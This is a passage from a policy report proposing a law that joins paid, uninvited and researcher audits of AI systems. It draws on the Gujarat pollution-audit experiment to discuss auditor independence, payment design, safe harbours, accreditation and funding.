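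The right to publicly accessible data will help researchers less with ChatGPT than it does with X. Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public, but most ChatGPT conversations are visible only to the user and OpenAI. Researchers can still question ChatGPT themselves or ask volunteers to donate their conversations. They will depend on Article 40(4) for data about its users as a whole, and therefore on Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland.

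## Designing one law that joins the three audits

OpenAI will choose and pay the firm that audits ChatGPT, just as employers in New York choose and pay the firms that audit their hiring software. A law that joins the three kinds of audit has to address this conflict of interest first, because outsiders' findings will do little good if the auditor has a financial reason to ignore them. The strongest evidence on how to address it comes from an experiment with factories in India.

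### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to cause serious pollution. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Under the scheme, audit teams needed specific degrees, the board recertified them every two years, and no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably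 not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested an alternative with the board in 2009 and 2010. (They call the auditors "third-party", but auditors whom the plants hired were second parties.) They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a new scheme and left the other 240 in the old one. The new scheme changed four things:

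- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

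Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants in the old scheme. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. Such false readings were 80% less common in the new scheme. Better audit firms joining the new scheme cannot explain the difference, because 15 of the 34 firms worked under both schemes that year and reported more violations under the new one.

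Plants in the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That wording is a little generous, because the fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old scheme. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though those plants had a record of violations and the readings were probably genuine.

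The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10% for plants less than 1.5 times over the limit.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The other parts probably depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the extra money, and an auditor whom the plant could replace would still have a reason to be lenient. The old scheme shows that accreditation and rotation are not enough on their own.

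Extra government inspections had less effect. In a report for one of the project's funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues describe how retired board staff increased inspections at some plants from roughly two to four a year. The board cited those plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

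In 2015, Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state, using software to match them. Plants pay a fixed fee, and the state kept the repeat checks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the national rules leave payment to later guidelines, so they do not yet rule out plants paying their auditors directly.

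### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The repeat checks worked because two competent teams can measure the same pollutant in the same way, and the law sets a limit for it. AI auditors often have neither an agreed metric nor a limit. Two honest auditors of Amsterdam's welfare model could have disagreed about which applicants it was biased against, because the answer depended on the metric. An accuracy bonus would have rewarded whichever auditor used the same metric as the checker. A repeat check also cannot settle whether a platform's measures to protect minors are "proportionate".

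Repeat checks would work better for some AI tests than for pollution measurements. A factory's waste changes from day to day, but a regulator can keep a copy of a model and repeat the same test on it. Checkers could also recalculate impact ratios for hiring tools from the original records. A law could link auditors' pay to accuracy for tests like these, and use assigned auditors and fixed fees for the rest.

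Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants, whereas five firms did all the audits in the first round under the DSA. Excluding firms that also audit a platform's accounts or sell it advice might leave the regulator with only two or three. New auditors would also need months to learn how a large platform works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years in complex fields such as finance, and the same would make sense for platforms.

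Evidence from other fields supports taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector prefer lenient ones. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had visited before. They recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. An oversight board would set the rules and discipline bad auditors, as a US board has done for financial auditors since the collapse of the energy company Enron. The EU has taken a step in this direction by having the Commission assign the outside assessor for a few AI systems, although the provider still pays.

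### Why paying only for faults can backfire

A regulator could instead offer auditors a bounty for each fault they find. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, use a mathematical model to show how this can go wrong. In the model, auditors decide whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see that decision before deciding whether to cut corners. Good auditors make companies behave safely, so they find no faults and earn no bounties. They then stop investing, and the companies start cutting corners again.

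The alternative is to pay auditors every time, but take the money back if they miss a fault that they should have found. In the model's main example, good auditing costs 1 unit more than poor auditing, poor auditors never catch anything, and the government offers 1.2 units. These are the auditor's profits when companies behave safely only under a good auditor:

| Payment | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
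|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | 1 unit lost | 0 |
| Regular payment, withdrawn after a missed fault | 0.2 units gained | 0 |

Gujarat's bonus avoided the problem with bounties because it rewarded accurate readings, so an auditor could earn it at a clean plant too.

The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that the government learns of every missed fault. A real regulator would learn of many only through journalists, researchers and the public, which is a good reason to connect their work to the paid audit. But auditors who could lose money over an outside finding would have a reason to dispute it. The law should therefore withdraw payment only for faults that a competent auditor would have found, and never for a gap that the auditor openly reported. Bova et al. also warn that strong incentives can slow companies down unnecessarily where the risk is low.

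### Which audits the state should do itself

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation, medical software and telecommunications. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves where the danger is great, the risks are uncertain and the evidence is sensitive. Private auditors tend to do more where many products need standard tests, as with radio devices.

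They apply this pattern to advanced AI. A public body, or experts it appoints, would run critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management and security and run standard black-box tests. By the same logic, private auditors would test hiring tools, since there are many such tools and testing them reveals few dangerous secrets.

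The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well the audits work, which weakens this argument. Aviation's arrangements may owe as much to history as to good design. The division of labour still seems sensible, but it would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff, many of them technical specialists, and up to a dozen people to test a model for a single threat.

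### How findings could pass between audits

Hartmann and colleagues propose an "audit ecosystem", a changing community of different auditors who work independently but share what they learn. In 2024 they recommended that all auditors publish their results unless the results contain trade secrets or other sensitive material. They also recommended a system for reporting harm and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These measures would let auditors learn more from one another, but Hartmann and colleagues say little about who must act on another auditor's finding. Without a duty to act, progress can be slow. In the case of Facebook's housing ads, six years passed between ProPublica's test and the settlement.

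The invented hiring firm from the start of this report shows how a law could fill this gap. The reporter who found the penalty for time out of work would send her method and results to the regulator, which would check only that another tester could repeat the work. The firm's paid auditor would then have, say, 90 days to test her claim on real applicants. The auditor could disagree with her, but would have to publish an answer and the evidence for it.

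Under such a duty, EY would have had to answer the campaigners' complaint about feed settings on Facebook and Instagram. The duty should also pass to the new auditor when a company changes auditors. Otherwise difficult questions could lapse, as FTI's did when X switched to BDO.

Information should flow the other way too. Each paid auditor would have to list the groups, harms and software versions that the audit did not cover. In the hiring example, the list would show that nobody had tested for bias by age or disability. The university team could use the list to choose a project and explain to the authority why it needed the data. Raji and colleagues want a public register with at least a summary of every audit, which would make such lists easy to find. If a gap concerns a dangerous capability, the auditor could report it only to the regulator.

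If the auditor and the reporter still disagree, the regulator could order a different auditor to re-test the same version of the software. The regulator should also have some audits re-tested at random, as in Gujarat. Otherwise, auditors would need to be careful only with companies that journalists were watching. In New York, state auditors found many potential problems in audits that the city's agency had already checked, which suggests that a regulator needs skilled help with this work.

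The law also needs a rule for which result counts when audits disagree. Under India's 2025 rules, a government official's report prevails over an auditor's if the official gives written reasons and a senior officer approves, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. That settles disputes quickly, but officials may know less about an AI system than the people who tested it. It would be better to publish all the results and let the regulator decide only what the company has to do next.

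Reports from the public could prompt work by both paid auditors and outside researchers. If thirty rejected applicants described similar problems, the regulator could send a question to the paid auditor and offer outside researchers money to investigate. Such reports can be a good guide. In research that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at later inspections. But a regulator cannot rely on complaints alone, because people in poorer areas are less likely to report problems such as damaged streets, and job applicants may not know that software has scored them.

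### When three audits share a blind spot

Suppose a hiring tool has a harmful fault and, using invented figures, the paid auditor has a 0.5 chance of finding it, an uninvited auditor 0.3 and a team of vetted researchers 0.2. If the three audits are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. The chance that at least one finds it is then 0.72, compared with 0.5 for the paid auditor alone.

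Now suppose that all three audits rely on the company's data, and that 40% of the time this data does not show the fault. The company may, for example, have deleted the records of applicants who gave up halfway through the form, without meaning to hide anything. The audits can then find the fault only in the other 60% of cases, so their combined chance of finding it falls to 0.6 × 0.72, or about 43%.

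| Situation | Chance that at least one audit finds the fault |
|---|---|
| The audits are independent | 72% |
| All three rely on the company's data | 43% |
| The same, but the paid auditor's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 53% |
| All three keep their original chances, but the uninvited auditor collects separate data | 55% |

With these figures, giving the weaker outside audit its own source of evidence helps slightly more than greatly improving the paid audit. If all the auditors depend on the same data, they can find the fault at most 60% of the time, however good they are. Different figures could reverse the order of the last two rows, but relying on the same data would still limit how often the auditors could find the fault.

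A law should protect ways of collecting evidence without the company's help, such as fake accounts, scraping and data donation, even if it also gives researchers official access. Otherwise companies could argue that official access makes these methods unnecessary. Auditors who use different data can still miss the same problem if they all test for the same things. For example, three teams that test only for bias by sex and ethnicity will all miss that a system penalises people for being ill.

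### Safe harbours

Uninvited auditors can collect their own data only if they can bear the legal risk. For example, X sued CCDH, and Raji and colleagues mention that the facial recognition company Clearview AI sent subpoenas to civil society groups.

Hartmann and colleagues would protect researchers, campaigners and journalists who audit in good faith, follow established standards and report their findings accurately. They also want the law to permit responsible scraping. The accuracy condition needs careful wording. The academics who tested Facebook's ad delivery later corrected one of their figures, and a company's lawyers could use an honest mistake like that to argue that the protection no longer applied. A safer rule would exclude only people who knowingly or recklessly publish false results.

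"Established standards" could cause similar trouble, because uninvited auditors often invent a test when no standard exists. *Gender Shades* needed a new set of faces to reveal what existing benchmarks had missed. The law could instead require auditors to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it secure and avoid disrupting the service. It could also require them to warn the company before publishing, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, as long as the company could not use the warning to delay publication indefinitely.

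### Accreditation

Accreditation makes the most sense for auditors whose conclusions a regulator will rely on. Training seems to improve auditors' work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made food inspections more accurate and consistent. Supplier auditors with more training also found more violations.

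The evidence for strict government licences is much weaker. Studies of accountants, dentists and teachers found mixed results or no clear gain in quality, and licences tend to reduce the number of people who can do the work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, open to campaign groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics. The body could withdraw accreditation from anyone who sold a company's information to a competitor or ignored security rules.

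Nobody should need accreditation to run an uninvited test on a product that the public can use. The regulator can judge the method when it receives the finding. Hartmann and colleagues take a similar view of basic access to high-risk systems.

### Who pays for outside work

A central fund could pay both the assigned auditors and the outsiders. In another invented example, 200 companies that sell hiring software each pay an average of €50,000 a year into the fund. It spends €8 million on 200 audits at €40,000 each, €1 million on repeating parts of 40 of them, and €1 million on grants for outside work. The repeat checks and grants add a quarter to the cost of the audits. Larger companies could pay more without making the auditors dependent on them, because the auditors' fees would not depend on what any one company paid.

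Hartmann and colleagues suggest that companies provide money for the government to manage, and that under the DSA the government could choose which researchers receive it. For the AI Act, they prefer a board with members from different groups, because governments also use high-risk AI. A board seems better in both cases, because a government could otherwise cut off money to researchers it dislikes without having to give a reason.

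Bounties create the same problem for outsiders. If the fund paid only for faults, researchers would earn nothing for careful tests that found none, and they would have a reason to exaggerate. The fund should approve a study based on its question and method, then pay for it whatever the result. It could still reserve some money for urgent work, since a journalist following a tip cannot wait six months for a grant.

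### Cost and duplicated work

Companies will object to the cost, and audits can be expensive. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules passed after Enron. In Gujarat, the new scheme cost about $1,300 per plant, while the researchers estimated the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and nobody has comparable ones for AI. A law could limit the cost by requiring yearly audits only for systems that can do serious harm, and a light check for the rest.

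Joined audits will sometimes duplicate work. In the independent version of the example, two or more audits find the same fault 25% of the time. This overlap is often worthwhile, because a company will find it harder to dismiss a result that two teams reached with different methods. It is wasteful when two teams use the same data to answer the same question without knowing about each other. The public register would help to prevent this.

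People might also send the regulator hundreds of weak claims, perhaps to harass a company or hide a serious finding among them. The regulator would need to group similar claims and reject those without a repeatable method. It should publish its reasons for each rejection, because otherwise it could quietly reject claims to protect companies.

### Leaks and selective measures

More auditors mean more people who could leak something, but auditors can pass on a finding without the data behind it. In the hiring example, the paid auditor can test the reporter's claim on real applications and publish only the average difference in scores. For deeper access, Raji and colleagues point to NIST's face recognition tests, in which companies run their models through a special interface instead of handing them over. Stein and colleagues add a risk particular to AI. Test questions may leak into a model's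 training data and make later results look too good. Auditors should therefore keep some questions secret, even from the company they are testing.

If one comparison out of twenty looks bad, an outsider reporting a problem could publish only that one, and a paid auditor could publish only the other nineteen. To prevent this, the law could require paid auditors and anyone with a grant to register their main measure before seeing the results and to report every comparison they made. Paid auditors answering an outsider's claim would have to use the outsider's measure first and could then add their own. This would let readers see whether a disagreement came from the facts or from the choice of measure, though it would not settle which measure is fairest.

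### The burden on unpaid outsiders

The AI Now Institute's objection, that audits shift work from rich companies to poorly funded outsiders, is the hardest to meet. A law that relied on campaigners to find faults could make this imbalance worse, because companies and regulators might do less themselves. Grants would help, but small groups would still have to spend time applying for them.

The duty to answer would help more, because it changes how much an outsider has to prove. At present, the reporter needs a study that can survive attack by the company's experts. If the paid auditor had to follow up her claim, the reporter would only need enough evidence to show that the question was reasonable, and the fund would pay for the larger study. People who had been ill and could no longer get an interview would only need to report what had happened to them, and the regulator would have to decide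 whether to investigate.
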